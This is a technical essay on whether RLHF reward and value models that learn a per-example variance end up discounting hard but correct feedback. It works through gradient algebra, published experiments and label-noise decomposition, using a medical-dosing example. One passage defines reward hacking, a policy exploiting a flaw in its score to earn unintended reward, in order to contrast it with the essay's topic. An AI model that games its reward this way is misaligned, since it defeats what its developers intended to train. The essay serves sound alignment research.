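# Can reward and value models discount hard feedback by learning their own uncertainty?

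## Feedback, learned variance and the argument to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially language models, on judgements of their outputs. People or other AI models judge which outputs are better. These judgements train a reward model, which can score any output, and its scores then train the policy, the model that people will use. Some reward models also estimate how uncertain each score is, and in several designs that estimate determines how much each judgement counts in the reward model's training. Such a model can lower its training loss either by predicting a judgement better or by rating it as more uncertain. Rating a judgement as uncertain does little harm if the judgement was noise, but if it was right and merely hard to learn, the model may never learn it.

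### From judgements to a policy

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard way to build a reward model. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score. The training data are prompts with two answers each and a record of which answer the judge preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, gives the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

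The likelihood of a judgement is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is the number that training reduces, here the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so an example with a larger gradient changes them more.

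Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. If the judge preferred A, the margin (the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other) is 1, the likelihood is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the judge preferred B, the margin is −1, the likelihood is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the likelihood, so the model gets a larger correction when the judge disagrees with it (0.73) than when the judge agrees (0.27).

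The same holds for models that learn from numbers instead of comparisons. For these models, the residual is the gap between the prediction and the label. If the loss is half the squared residual, its gradient with respect to the prediction is equal in size to the residual, so doubling the residual doubles the gradient.

A value model, also known as a critic, predicts the return from a given point, which is the total reward from there to the end. In language-model training, according to Lambert, the value model is usually another copy of the language model. It makes a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), and training minimizes the squared error between these predictions and the returns that the policy obtained.

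To train the policy, the developer samples answers from it and scores them with the reward model. The developer then subtracts the value model's prediction from the score to get the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Under either method the policy learns from differences in score, so if the reward model gives a good answer and a bad one the same score, its feedback does not favour the good one.

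### The second output

The idea of a network that predicts its own error bars is more than thirty years old. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added one extra output unit to a small neural network. The ordinary output predicted the target and the extra one predicted the variance, meaning how much spread to expect around that prediction for that input. Nobody has to supply the correct variances. If the errors follow a bell curve, maximum likelihood gives a loss that trains both outputs at once:

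loss = ½ log v + r² / 2v

Here r is the residual and v is the predicted variance, with a constant omitted. A larger v shrinks the residual term but increases the logarithm term. The pull on the main prediction is now r/v instead of r. Raising v from 1 to 4 cuts that pull to a quarter and adds about 0.69 to the loss through the logarithm. The total loss still falls whenever the squared residual exceeds about 1.85.

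Nix and Weigend saw this weighting as a benefit. It lowers the effective learning rate where the data are noisy, so training concentrates where small errors are possible. They tested the method by training on 1,000 points from an artificial curve whose noise level they controlled. On 100,000 fresh points, the squared error (as a share of the target's overall variance) fell from 0.593 with ordinary training to 0.570. The true curve would have scored 0.563, so the method removed most of the avoidable error. The fit improved considerably in the less noisy regions and worsened slightly in the noisier ones.

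Their second test, which matters more for the present question, used measurements of a laser's intensity. The noise in those data was small, roughly uniform and known in advance, since it came from rounding. The learned variance still differed across inputs because it reflected the network's own misfit. Nix and Weigend explained that the predicted error is the sum of the noise in the system and the shortcomings of the model.

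They also warned that if the weighting has much influence early on, the network treats whatever it has not yet learned as noisy. Such points are "erroneously discounted", and the network learns little more from them. To prevent this, they trained in three phases. They first fitted the prediction alone, with a constant variance. Next they froze it and fitted the variance on the other half of the data. Finally, they trained everything together.

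Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied learned variance to large image networks. They meant it to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's lack of knowledge and which more data would remove. They called the weighting "learned loss attenuation" and presented it as protection against bad labels, since a network could learn to reduce their effect. They wrote that the model "can learn to ignore the data – but is penalised for that", because the logarithm in the loss grows if the network calls everything uncertain.

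Their gains were modest. On Make3D, a test of estimating depth from a single photograph, learned variance reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but did not improve the root mean squared error (3.92 before, 3.93 after). In segmentation, where the network assigns every pixel to a category, it raised the standard overlap score from 67.1 to 67.4 on street scenes and from 36.5 to 37.1 on indoor scenes. Adding epistemic uncertainty raised those scores to 67.5 and 37.3. All these figures are averages over whole test sets, so we can't tell from them how accurate the predictions were on the hardest pixels.

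In their summary, Kendall and Gal attribute the improvement to attenuation of "systematic noise and difficult concepts". The method is meant to attenuate noise, but a difficult concept may be exactly what the developer wanted the network to learn.

Researchers have since added the second output to language-model reward models. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) put two small layers on top of a shared language model, one for the mean reward and one for its variance. They model the variance because annotators often split their votes, and a plain Bradley-Terry model can represent a split only by moving the two scores closer together. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also uses the reward model's uncertainty in policy training, because otherwise a confusing answer with an extremely high or low score can receive an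 outsized advantage.

### Doses and matters of taste

In a simplified case, a reward model learns to rate medical answers that experts have labelled +1 (good) or −1 (bad). In one group, the answers name the right drug and read well, but some contain subtle dosage errors. The experts label this group consistently and correctly. The answers in the other group differ only in matters of taste, such as whether the tone is brisk or warm, and their labels are effectively random.

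Early in training, the model cannot predict the labels in either group, so it predicts about 0 for both. Every residual then has size 1, so a variance of 1 fits both groups equally well at this stage. A model that learned to check the dose could reduce the dosage residuals to zero. Further learning would not help with the taste labels, because 0 is already the best prediction and the squared residual stays at 1. A variance of 1 therefore correctly describes the taste labels, but for the dosage labels it reflects only how little the model has learned so far.

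Both halves of the example have some basis in fact. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader checks an answer against. In one case it reports, an answer with a hundredfold dose error received a score indistinguishable from the safe answer's. The graders did not learn a variance, so the case shows only that automated scoring can miss this kind of mistake.

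*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgements of AI answers to health questions and found disagreement in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The physicians agreed on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split on borderline ones. A few harsh graders cannot explain the disagreement, since physician identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so the disagreement is not purely random, unlike the coin tosses in the example.

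### Five premises

Training lowers the loss, and a larger variance is one way to lower it, so a model might "dodge" the dosage labels without any intent to do so. This differs from reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) both describe as a policy exploiting a flaw in its score or environment to earn reward in an unintended way. It also differs from abstention, a term *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses for a model declining to give a definitive answer, for example by replying "I don't know".

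The argument that a dodge does harm has five premises, and the following sections test them.

1. The model controls an example's weight. With the loss above this is simple algebra, because the variance divides the pull and the model itself outputs the variance. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model has no such output. Models that do have one can use it in other ways, and then the algebra needs doing afresh.

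2. That control responds to misfit, whatever its cause. Nix and Weigend noted that their rule for training the variance output amounts to fitting a separate network to the squared errors. A squared error of 1 from a coin toss and a squared error of 1 from an unlearned dosage rule give it the same target. More training might separate the two, if the dosage errors shrink.

3. Down-weighted examples then stay unfitted. This is the step most open to doubt, since a weaker pull is still a pull and could merely mean slower learning. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argue that the effect feeds on itself, so that badly fitted regions lose more and more weight as the rest improves. Against that, the three-phase training of 1994 is evidence that the order of training can prevent the trouble. If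 the model has learned about doses before the variance begins to move, it has no large dosage errors left to discount.

4. The down-weighted examples include feedback that matters. If the model discounted only quarrels over tone, nobody would mind. Seitzer and colleagues looked at which points their network had neglected in a task of predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it. These turned out to be the most important ones, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. That is one simple simulated task, and it says little about how often the same would happen with human judgements.

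5. The policy inherits the gap. For a reward model the route is short. If right and wrong doses get nearly the same score, the policy has almost no incentive to get doses right, much as Farrow and colleagues observe that errors a rubric does not register go unpenalised in training. For a value model the route is less certain. Lambert points out that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy update unchanged so long as the baseline does not depend on the action under judgement. A value model that is wrong about hard cases may then only make training noisier. Many methods, however, also use the value predicted for the next step as a stand-in for rewards still to come, and an error there can push the policy in the wrong direction.

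## How a learned variance shrinks the pull of badly fitted examples

The first two premises are that the model controls each example's weight and that it lowers the weight of badly fitted examples, whatever the cause of the poor fit. Both follow from the gradients of the Gaussian likelihood loss. The third premise, that down-weighted examples stay unfitted, doesn't follow from the gradients alone, and the relevant experiments have had conflicting results.

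### The two gradients

For a residual r and a learned variance v, the loss ½ log v + r²/2v has one gradient for each output:

gradient for the prediction = r / v

gradient for the variance = (v − r²) / 2v²

The variance gradient is negative when v is below r² and positive when v is above it, so gradient descent moves v toward r², where it settles. Under squared error, the pull on the prediction has size |r|, but with v at r² it has size |r|/r² = 1/|r|, so it weakens as the residual grows.

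Take an easy example with a residual of 0.1 and a hard one with a residual of 2:

| | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 2 |
| Pull under squared error | 0.1 | 2 |
| Best variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Pull under the likelihood loss | 10 | 0.5 |

Squared error favours the hard example 20 to 1. The likelihood loss favours the easy one 20 to 1.

When v equals r², the loss is log |r| + ½, so halving any residual lowers it by 0.69. Under squared error, halving the hard residual lowers the loss by 1.5, while halving the easy one lowers it by less than 0.004. With a learned variance, improving an already good prediction therefore lowers the loss as much as making the same proportional improvement to a bad one.

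In practice the model can't fit a separate variance to every example, because the variance is a function of the input. It settles near the average squared residual of inputs that the model represents in similar ways. Examples within such a group share roughly one variance, so those with larger residuals still pull harder, as they do under squared error. The order reverses between groups that the model represents differently, where examples from the group with larger typical residuals pull less.

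If the medical example also includes a third group of answers, which name the wrong drug, the model soon learns to mark them down. Their residuals fall to 0.1 and their variance to 0.01, while the residuals and variance of the dosage answers stay at 1. Each wrong-drug answer now has a pull of 10 and each dosage answer a pull of 1, although the model has far more left to learn from the dosage labels.

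High variances can also be slow to come down. Suppose a residual has just halved and the variance has not yet changed. If v is 4 and r² is now 1, the variance gradient is about 0.09. If v is 0.04 and r² is now 0.01, the gradient is about 9.4, a hundred times larger. This difference disappears when the network outputs the logarithm of the variance instead, because the gradient is then 0.375 in both cases.

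### A loop between poor fit and low weight

Seitzer and colleagues describe how these gradients could leave a network stuck with a poor fit. Early in training, the network's internal features are too coarse to fit the target in some regions of the input space. Residuals there stay large, so the learned variance rises to match them and the pull of those examples weakens. Where the fit improves, the variance drops and the pull grows. Because all regions share the same parameters, the next updates mostly improve the regions that already fit well, which widens the gap in pull.

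They also describe the effect as a form of resampling. The gradient for the prediction is proportional to the one that squared-error training would produce on a dataset where each example appears with a frequency proportional to 1/v. An example with a hundred times the variance of another is therefore weighted as if it appeared a hundred times less often.

Their main demonstration uses 1,000 evenly spaced points over twelve periods of a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4, plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units each reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but with the likelihood loss it still had not fitted the whole curve after 10 million. At that point, each point in the unfitted region had an effective share of the training of about 0.00001, compared with 0.001 under equal weighting.

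A flat line through the wave has a mean squared error of 0.08, while a perfect fit leaves only the noise variance of 0.0001. Once the network fits one stretch of the wave, each point there can therefore weigh 800 times as much as a point in a stretch it has not fitted.

The failure persisted when Seitzer and colleagues repeated the run with other random seeds and optimiser settings. None of those settings brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, ten times the best possible value. Larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better, but most combinations still failed.

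The weighting is only part of the cause. The network first learns roughly the best straight line through the wave. Errors above and below that line balance out, so small changes bring no improvement. Seitzer and colleagues measured how much the network's features vary from place to place. The features became finer in the parts of the curve that the network later fitted and stayed coarse where it got stuck. So the coarse features create a plateau, and the weighting makes it much harder for the network to leave it.

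The effect also appeared in less artificial data. In ObjectSlide, the sliding-object task, the network trained on 60,000 steps of random actions. Its root mean squared error on test data was 0.0192 with the likelihood loss, nearly three times the 0.0068 with squared error.

The residuals show that the extra error came from the hard points, the physical interactions. On a logarithmic scale, the residuals formed a single peak with squared error but several with the likelihood loss. The network trained with the likelihood loss fitted the easy points very precisely but left a long tail of large errors on the hard ones, for which it predicted high uncertainty. Much of that tail must have been learnable, since the same kind of network reached a far lower overall error when trained with squared error.

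Seitzer and colleagues checked the weights more directly on a robot-arm task, Fetch-PickAndPlace. Some spread in the weights is reasonable because some points are harder to predict than others. To estimate how much, they calculated the weights implied by the squared residuals of a network trained with squared error. The likelihood loss gave many points far less weight than this reference, and it effectively never sampled some of them. The test error was also higher, at 0.00163 against 0.00103.

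### Why the weights might not matter

The main objection to the third premise is that the true mean still minimises the loss, as Seitzer and colleagues accept. If the training data contain many labels for the same input, the average gradient is the gap between the prediction and the average label, divided by v. For any finite v, this is zero only when the prediction equals the average label. A network that could set each prediction freely would therefore reach the same predictions however the examples were weighted.

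The hard example from the table would still be fitted eventually if it had its own parameter and its variance always equaled its squared residual. Its pull would then be 1/|r|, and under very small steps r² would fall at a constant rate. Starting from an r² of 4, it would take 400 times as long to reach zero as the easy example, which starts from 0.01. Its pull would strengthen along the way, because the loop can also run in the helpful direction, where a better fit lowers the variance and so raises the weight.

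On this view, weights should matter only when capacity, data or training time is limited. Suppose a very simple model must predict a single number for two groups of equal size. The labels in the first group are all 0, with a variance of 0.01, and the labels in the second are all 1, with a variance of 1. With equal weights the model would predict 0.5, but with inverse-variance weights it would predict about 0.01, so the second group has little effect on the prediction. A larger model could fit both groups by making a separate prediction for each.

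The sine test counts against this objection. The same network fits the curve under squared error, so it had enough capacity. Training was also long by normal standards, since 10 million updates in batches of 100 made a million passes over the 1,000 points. The loss had its minimum in the right place, but the network did not reach it. Still, this is one small network on one artificial curve, and larger models might behave differently.

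### What happened when training ran to convergence

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested learned variances on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, and generally did not see the problem. Their largest set of comparisons uses QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed chemical properties. They trained for up to 1,000 passes over 110,000 molecules, and used the error of the mean prediction on held-out data, not the likelihood, to decide when to stop. The table gives the mean absolute errors on test molecules, averaged over three runs.

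| Property | Squared error | Learned variance | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | 0.077 | 0.044 | −43% |
| Highest occupied orbital energy | 26.6 | 25.4 | −5% |
| Lowest unoccupied orbital energy | 19.1 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Gap between the two | 43.4 | 43.6 | under +1% |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.28 | 1.25 | −2% |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | 5.64 | 5.89 | +4% |
| Internal energy | 5.59 | 6.00 | +7% |
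| Enthalpy | 5.61 | 6.01 | +7% |
| Free energy | 7.21 | 7.55 | +5% |
| Heat capacity | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 |

The large gain on polarisability means little, because the squared-error runs differed widely from one another. On most other properties the two methods are close. The four losses, of 4% to 7%, are too large for variation between runs to explain, but they are on closely related energies and so are nearly a single finding. It is also unclear whether discounting caused them, because the variances learned in joint training were nearly constant across test molecules on exactly these targets.

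None of these errors is close to the threefold error of ObjectSlide, but they are averages and could hide worse errors on a small group of hard molecules.

Jordahn and colleagues saw the opposite failure. Large networks can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. As a residual approaches zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance v approaches 1/(2v). This is always positive and grows as v shrinks, so training pushes the variance down faster and faster. On new molecules the residuals are not zero, and a variance near zero gives them a very low likelihood. For the highest occupied orbital energy, the average likelihood loss on test data was 281. It fell to −1.94 after Jordahn and colleagues multiplied all the variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data.

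In a reward model, a collapse of this kind would mean that the model had memorised all the judgements it was trained on, including the disputed ones about tone. It would no longer discount the dosage labels, because it would have fitted them too. This would not show whether it had learned a rule about doses or just the individual cases.

Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier work found such poor means because researchers often stopped training, or chose their settings, based on the likelihood on validation data (held-out data used for such choices). That likelihood can start to worsen once the variances shrink too far, even if the mean is still improving, so stopping at the best likelihood can leave the mean half-trained.

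The explanation fits some of the earlier evidence. Seitzer and colleagues trained on ObjectSlide for up to 5,000 passes and kept the version with the best validation likelihood, as they did for the robot arm. In a test on estimating depth from photographs, they instead kept the version with the lowest relative error, and training with the likelihood loss did only about 2% worse than training with squared error (0.3854 against 0.3776). The task and network also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The stopping rule can't explain the sine test, because the error there stayed high throughout training.

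### When the network also pays for complexity

The objection assumes that training minimises only the likelihood loss. Developers often add regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that favours smoother functions. The true mean then may no longer minimise the total loss, because fitting it adds to the penalty.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, used one network for the mean and another for the variance, and varied both the total penalty and how it was split between them. With a heavy penalty on both, neither network fitted the data. With the penalty mostly on the mean, the mean became flat and the variance network fitted the residuals as if they were noise. With little penalty on the mean, the mean network fitted every label and the variance collapsed. Both networks adapted sensibly to the data only in a fairly narrow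 region between these extremes.

The borders between some of these regions were sharp, so a small change in the penalty could change the outcome. Wong-Toi and colleagues found similar maps for an artificial sine curve and four standard datasets (concrete, housing, power plants and yachts). They write that "just the tiniest amount of regularization on the mean network" can make a flat prediction preferable.

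To explain the maps, they replaced the networks with idealised smooth functions and derived the conditions that the best solution must meet. At that solution, the pull of the data balances the resistance of the penalty, which is proportional to how sharply the mean function curves. Under squared error, a residual r has a pull of r, so a large residual can persist only where the function curves sharply. If the variance is free to match the residual, the pull is 1/r, so a nearly flat function with large residuals can be a stable solution, whereas squared error would keep correcting it.

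In the same equations, the penalty's local strength is divided by how common the input is, so the penalty is stronger for rare inputs and makes predictions for them simpler. If subtle dosage errors are rare in the feedback, this makes them harder to fit, in addition to the effect of the weighting.

Training the mean first, as Nix and Weigend suggest, may not be enough here. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained only the mean for the first half of training, and the flat region still appeared. Starting from a well-fitted mean helps only if the final loss doesn't favour a flat one.

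A longer version of the work, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), weakens the objection in another way. It proves that the idealised problem has no finite minimum without a penalty, and that penalising only the mean or only the variance is not enough to fix this. Once the model fits a single label exactly, shrinking that example's variance lowers the loss without limit. The true mean minimises the average loss over unlimited data, but a flexible model trained on a finite dataset can always reach a lower loss.

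This also means that a low training loss is poor evidence of learning. Seitzer and colleagues stopped variances from falling below about 0.00000001. A perfectly fitted example at that floor adds −9.2 to the loss, while a hard example with a residual of 2 adds +1.2, so one memorised label can cancel out the loss from seven hard examples that the model never learned.

The claim about the tiniest amount of regularisation is probably too strong for large networks. Jordahn and colleagues used weight decay, a common form of regularisation, and their models' means did not go flat. However, their optimiser applies the decay separately from the loss, so the penalty is not quite the same, and they had far more data than the smaller benchmarks provide.

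### Fixed weights in deep classifiers

Research on importance weighting, where the developer sets the weights by hand, is also relevant here. It deals with classification, and a Bradley-Terry reward model is in effect a classifier.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed the predictions. After 1,000 passes over the 10,000 images, the share of test images labelled as dogs no longer had any clear relation to the weights. The same happened when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could still fit every label.

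This happens because the classification loss is close to e^−m for a large margin m, so dividing an example's weight by 256 has the same effect as adding about 5.5 to its margin. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less as the margins grow.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this. When a linear model can separate the classes, the weights affect how fast it approaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary lies. The approach is very slow because their bound on the remaining gap shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset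 Shift* (2025), a small project that repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, found the same strong early effect, which later faded.

Xu and colleagues also let a second model learn the weights during training. The weights were at first related to how hard each example was, then drifted towards a single constant. This is only limited reassurance about learned variances, because the result depends on limits that keep every weight within a fixed range. The limits in the sine and ObjectSlide experiments allowed variances from 0.00000001 to 1,000, a ratio of a hundred billion to one.

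At such extremes, down-weighting begins to resemble deletion, which does have lasting effects. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class and stayed there, even when they weighted the loss to compensate. Some examples in the robot-arm task are effectively never sampled, so they may be closer to deleted examples than to examples with a weight of 1/256.

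A regularisation penalty on large parameters stops the margins from growing indefinitely, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' influence. They found no such effect from dropout, which regularises by randomly switching off units during training and doesn't penalise large parameters.

### One pass over the data

Most of the reassuring results come from long training. Many reward models, however, train for only about one pass over their preference data, because more passes tend to make them memorise the labels. A developer with little data may make several passes, but hundreds would be unusual.

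In a single pass, the model updates on each judgement once, at the weight set by the variance at that moment, and never returns to it at a higher weight. This makes the failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe more likely. Variance collapse through memorisation, which Jordahn and colleagues observed, is unlikely because the model predicts each label before seeing it.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of passes over the data could matter. Suppose a model needs the equivalent of 10,000 fully weighted examples to learn to check doses, and the data contain 20,000. The first 5,000 count fully. By then the model has learned the easy material, and the remaining 15,000 count for a tenth each. The total after one pass is 6,500, short of the 10,000 needed. A second pass at a tenth of full weight brings it to 8,500, and a third to 10,500. The weighting therefore only delays learning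 to check doses if the developer trains for three passes, but prevents it if they stop after one.

The closest experiment to a real reward model is another one by Byrd and Lipton. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes over the data. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to settle, so the weights still had a large influence at the usual length of training. However, these weights were fixed and applied to whole classes, and a learned variance might never produce weights this extreme in so few passes.

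The effect should be milder in reward models than in the sine test. Reward models start from a language model that has already learned rich features, so the coarse features that trapped the small network should be less of a problem. A short run also gives the loop less time to build up. The tabular tests by Jordahn and colleagues offer some support, although even those runs made several passes over the data. They stopped before the variances collapsed, and the average errors were slightly lower with a learned variance than with squared error: 0.291 against 0.308 on California house prices, and 5.92 against 5.99 on predicting a song's release year.

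## Noise, difficulty and error: what a learned variance measures

A reward model loses little by down-weighting labels that carried no information. Whether they carried any depends on why their residuals were large. There are four main causes:

- Random labels: the same person might choose differently on another day.
- Real disagreement between groups: some people prefer a brisk tone and others a warm one, and each of them would choose the same way again.
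- Mislabelling: the annotator slipped, misread the answer or missed something in it.
- Hard-but-correct feedback: the label is right and other competent judges would give the same one, but the model can't predict it yet.

A variance output that learns from residuals responds to all four. For any one input, the average squared residual is the sum of two terms:

average squared residual = variance of the labels + (average label − prediction)²

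The learned variance moves towards this sum, so it rises both when the labels vary and when the prediction is inaccurate. In the medical example, the labels are +1 or −1 and the model starts by predicting 0. The table adds a case in which the correct label is +1 but annotators get it wrong one time in ten.

| Cause | Variance of the labels | Squared gap at the start | Learned variance at the start | Learned variance after a perfect fit |
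|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even split between groups | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mislabelling, one in ten | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Hard but correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned variance starts at 1 for all four causes. The values separate only if the model learns to predict the average label in each case, and the weighting may slow that learning. Jordahn and colleagues write that the variance "absorbs the total predictive residual error" and treats it as aleatoric.

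Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with an artificial curve. The curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where the noise is large. They fitted a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. They used the average of the networks' learned variances as the aleatoric estimate and the disagreement between the networks' predictions as the epistemic estimate.

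Regularisation made the networks miss the true curve on the left. The aleatoric estimate there was well above the real noise, while the epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks largely made the same mistake. A developer who trusted these estimates would wrongly conclude that the data on the left were noisy and that a better model wouldn't help.

### One label or ten

Suppose ten experts judge two answers, one with a subtle dosage error and one with a brisk tone. All ten mark the first −1, while five mark the second +1 and five mark it −1. A developer who pays for only one label per answer might get −1 for both, in which case the untrained model's squared residual is again 1 for both.

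If a model can't distinguish right doses from wrong ones, collecting more answers with one label each doesn't help it tell difficulty from noise. The labels on 1,000 dosage answers, half of them right, split 500 to 500, and the labels on 1,000 answers that differ only in tone split about the same way. Ten labels per answer make the difference obvious, because the labels on each dosage answer agree, while the labels on tone vary like coin tosses, which all land the same way in only one of every 512 sets of ten.

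Two labels per answer are enough to separate the groups on average, if the judges work independently. The product of the two residuals then averages to the squared gap between the average label and the prediction. Half the squared difference between the two labels averages to the variance of the labels. These averages are 1 and 0 for the dosage answers, and 0 and 1 for the tone answers.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, make the same point with X-rays. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each scan in a group. Either the scans are ambiguous, or half clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't distinguish them. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree half the time on the ambiguous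 scans and never on the clear ones.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their model predicts two labels for the same input and can use one to predict the other. If the first label improves the prediction of the second, the model's single-label prediction didn't match the true distribution of labels. One expert's label would raise the probability of a matching second label from 0.5 to 1 for a dosage answer, but leave it at 0.5 for a tone answer. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies, the model also correctly estimates how far its single-label predictions are from the true distribution, on average over inputs that it treats alike.

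They also note that this is impossible in general with one label per input and no assumptions about the data. Single labels can still be enough if the model happens to learn the dosing rule. If it doesn't, the developer can't tell why the residuals stay large.

Repeat labels also have limits. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once. Asking the same expert twice would reveal randomness in that expert's labels, but finding stable differences in taste requires asking different experts. And if all ten experts miss the same error, repeat labels can't distinguish their unanimous answer from feedback that is hard but correct.

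### When down-weighting is right

The case for down-weighting rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, with independent errors that average zero and have variances v₁ and v₂. Any weighted average w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂ of the two measurements is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Its variance is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

A weighted average of two independent measurements, with variances v₁ and v₂ and weights w and 1 − w, has the smallest variance when w·v₁ = (1 − w)·v₂. Each measurement's weight should therefore be proportional to one over its variance. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give the average a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights.

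The same reasoning extends to any number of measurements and to linear regression. If the noise variances are known, the errors are independent and the model has the right form, inverse-variance weighting gives the most precise linear unbiased estimate. Weighting by the wrong variances can give a less precise estimate than not weighting. With the weights swapped to 0.2 and 0.8, the variance of the average is 2.6.

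The Gaussian likelihood loss applies this weighting with learned variances instead of known ones. How well that works depends on what causes the residuals.

The conditions nearly hold for random labels. The errors average zero, and the only condition not met is that the variances are known. The model can estimate them reasonably well once it predicts the average label.

When groups really disagree, there is no single quantity to measure, so a model that assumes one has the wrong form. If 70% of people prefer the brisk answer (labeled +1) and 30% the warm one (labeled −1), the average label is 0.4, which describes neither group. Inverse-variance weighting may help the model estimate that average, but that doesn't mean the policy should aim for it.

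Mislabelling breaks the condition that errors average zero. If labels are +1 or -1, one wrong label in ten moves the average for a clearly good answer from 1 to 0.8, and if most annotators miss a dosage error, the average has the wrong sign. Down-weighting can limit the damage if the mistakes are concentrated in inputs that the model can recognise, such as very long answers. It can't single out mistakes that are spread evenly, because the variance depends on the input, and a mislabelled answer looks like similar answers with correct labels.

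When feedback is hard but correct, the learned variance is wrong because the model's prediction is wrong. The theorem is about noise, and these labels have almost none. If the true noise variance were 0.01 for the dosage labels and 1 for the tone labels, the best weighting would give each dosage label 100 times the weight of a tone label, but the learned variances at the start of training give them equal weight. With the correct variances, the theorem is therefore an argument against discounting the dosage labels.

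### A gain in electricity forecasts

Learning a scale can improve the main prediction in practice. Cataldo (2026), in *HALO*, took three neural networks that forecast electricity prices and added an output for the spread around each forecast. The table shows the average test errors across five markets.

| Forecaster | Squared error | With learned scale | Change | Absolute error | With learned scale | Change |
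|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.3117 | 0.3037 | −2.6% | 0.2637 | 0.2591 | −1.7% |
| GCGNet | 0.3440 | 0.2873 | −16.5% | 0.2843 | 0.2529 | −11.0% |
| CrossLinear | 0.3095 | 0.2981 | −3.7% | 0.2686 | 0.2580 | −3.9% |

The learned scale gave lower errors in 28 of the 30 comparisons by model, market and error measure. Both exceptions were TimeXer's forecasts for Germany. Squared error gives the most weight to large misses, so the learned scale probably didn't make forecasts for the hardest hours worse overall.

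The size of the gains is uncertain, since each figure comes from a single training run. More than half of GCGNet's improvement in squared error came from the German market. Two of the models, TimeXer and CrossLinear, used a softened version of the Gaussian loss, the beta-weighted likelihood with beta at 0.5. Under this loss the gradient on the prediction is r/√v, so once v has settled at r², hard and easy examples have gradients of equal size. GCGNet, which gained the most, used a loss based on absolute errors without this softening.

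Cataldo notes that Stirn and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when a learned variance made the main predictions of four networks worse. None of those networks was a forecaster, and all were much smaller. Cataldo's explanation is that electricity prices are more volatile at some times than at others, which gives the scale output some real noise to learn. This is plausible and fits the theorem, but nobody has tested it directly. Preference data for a reward model may have less noise of this kind, or noise that is harder to predict from the text.

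### Can a model separate noise from ignorance?

If a model could reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, it could down-weight only the noisy labels. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether any method reliably separates the two.

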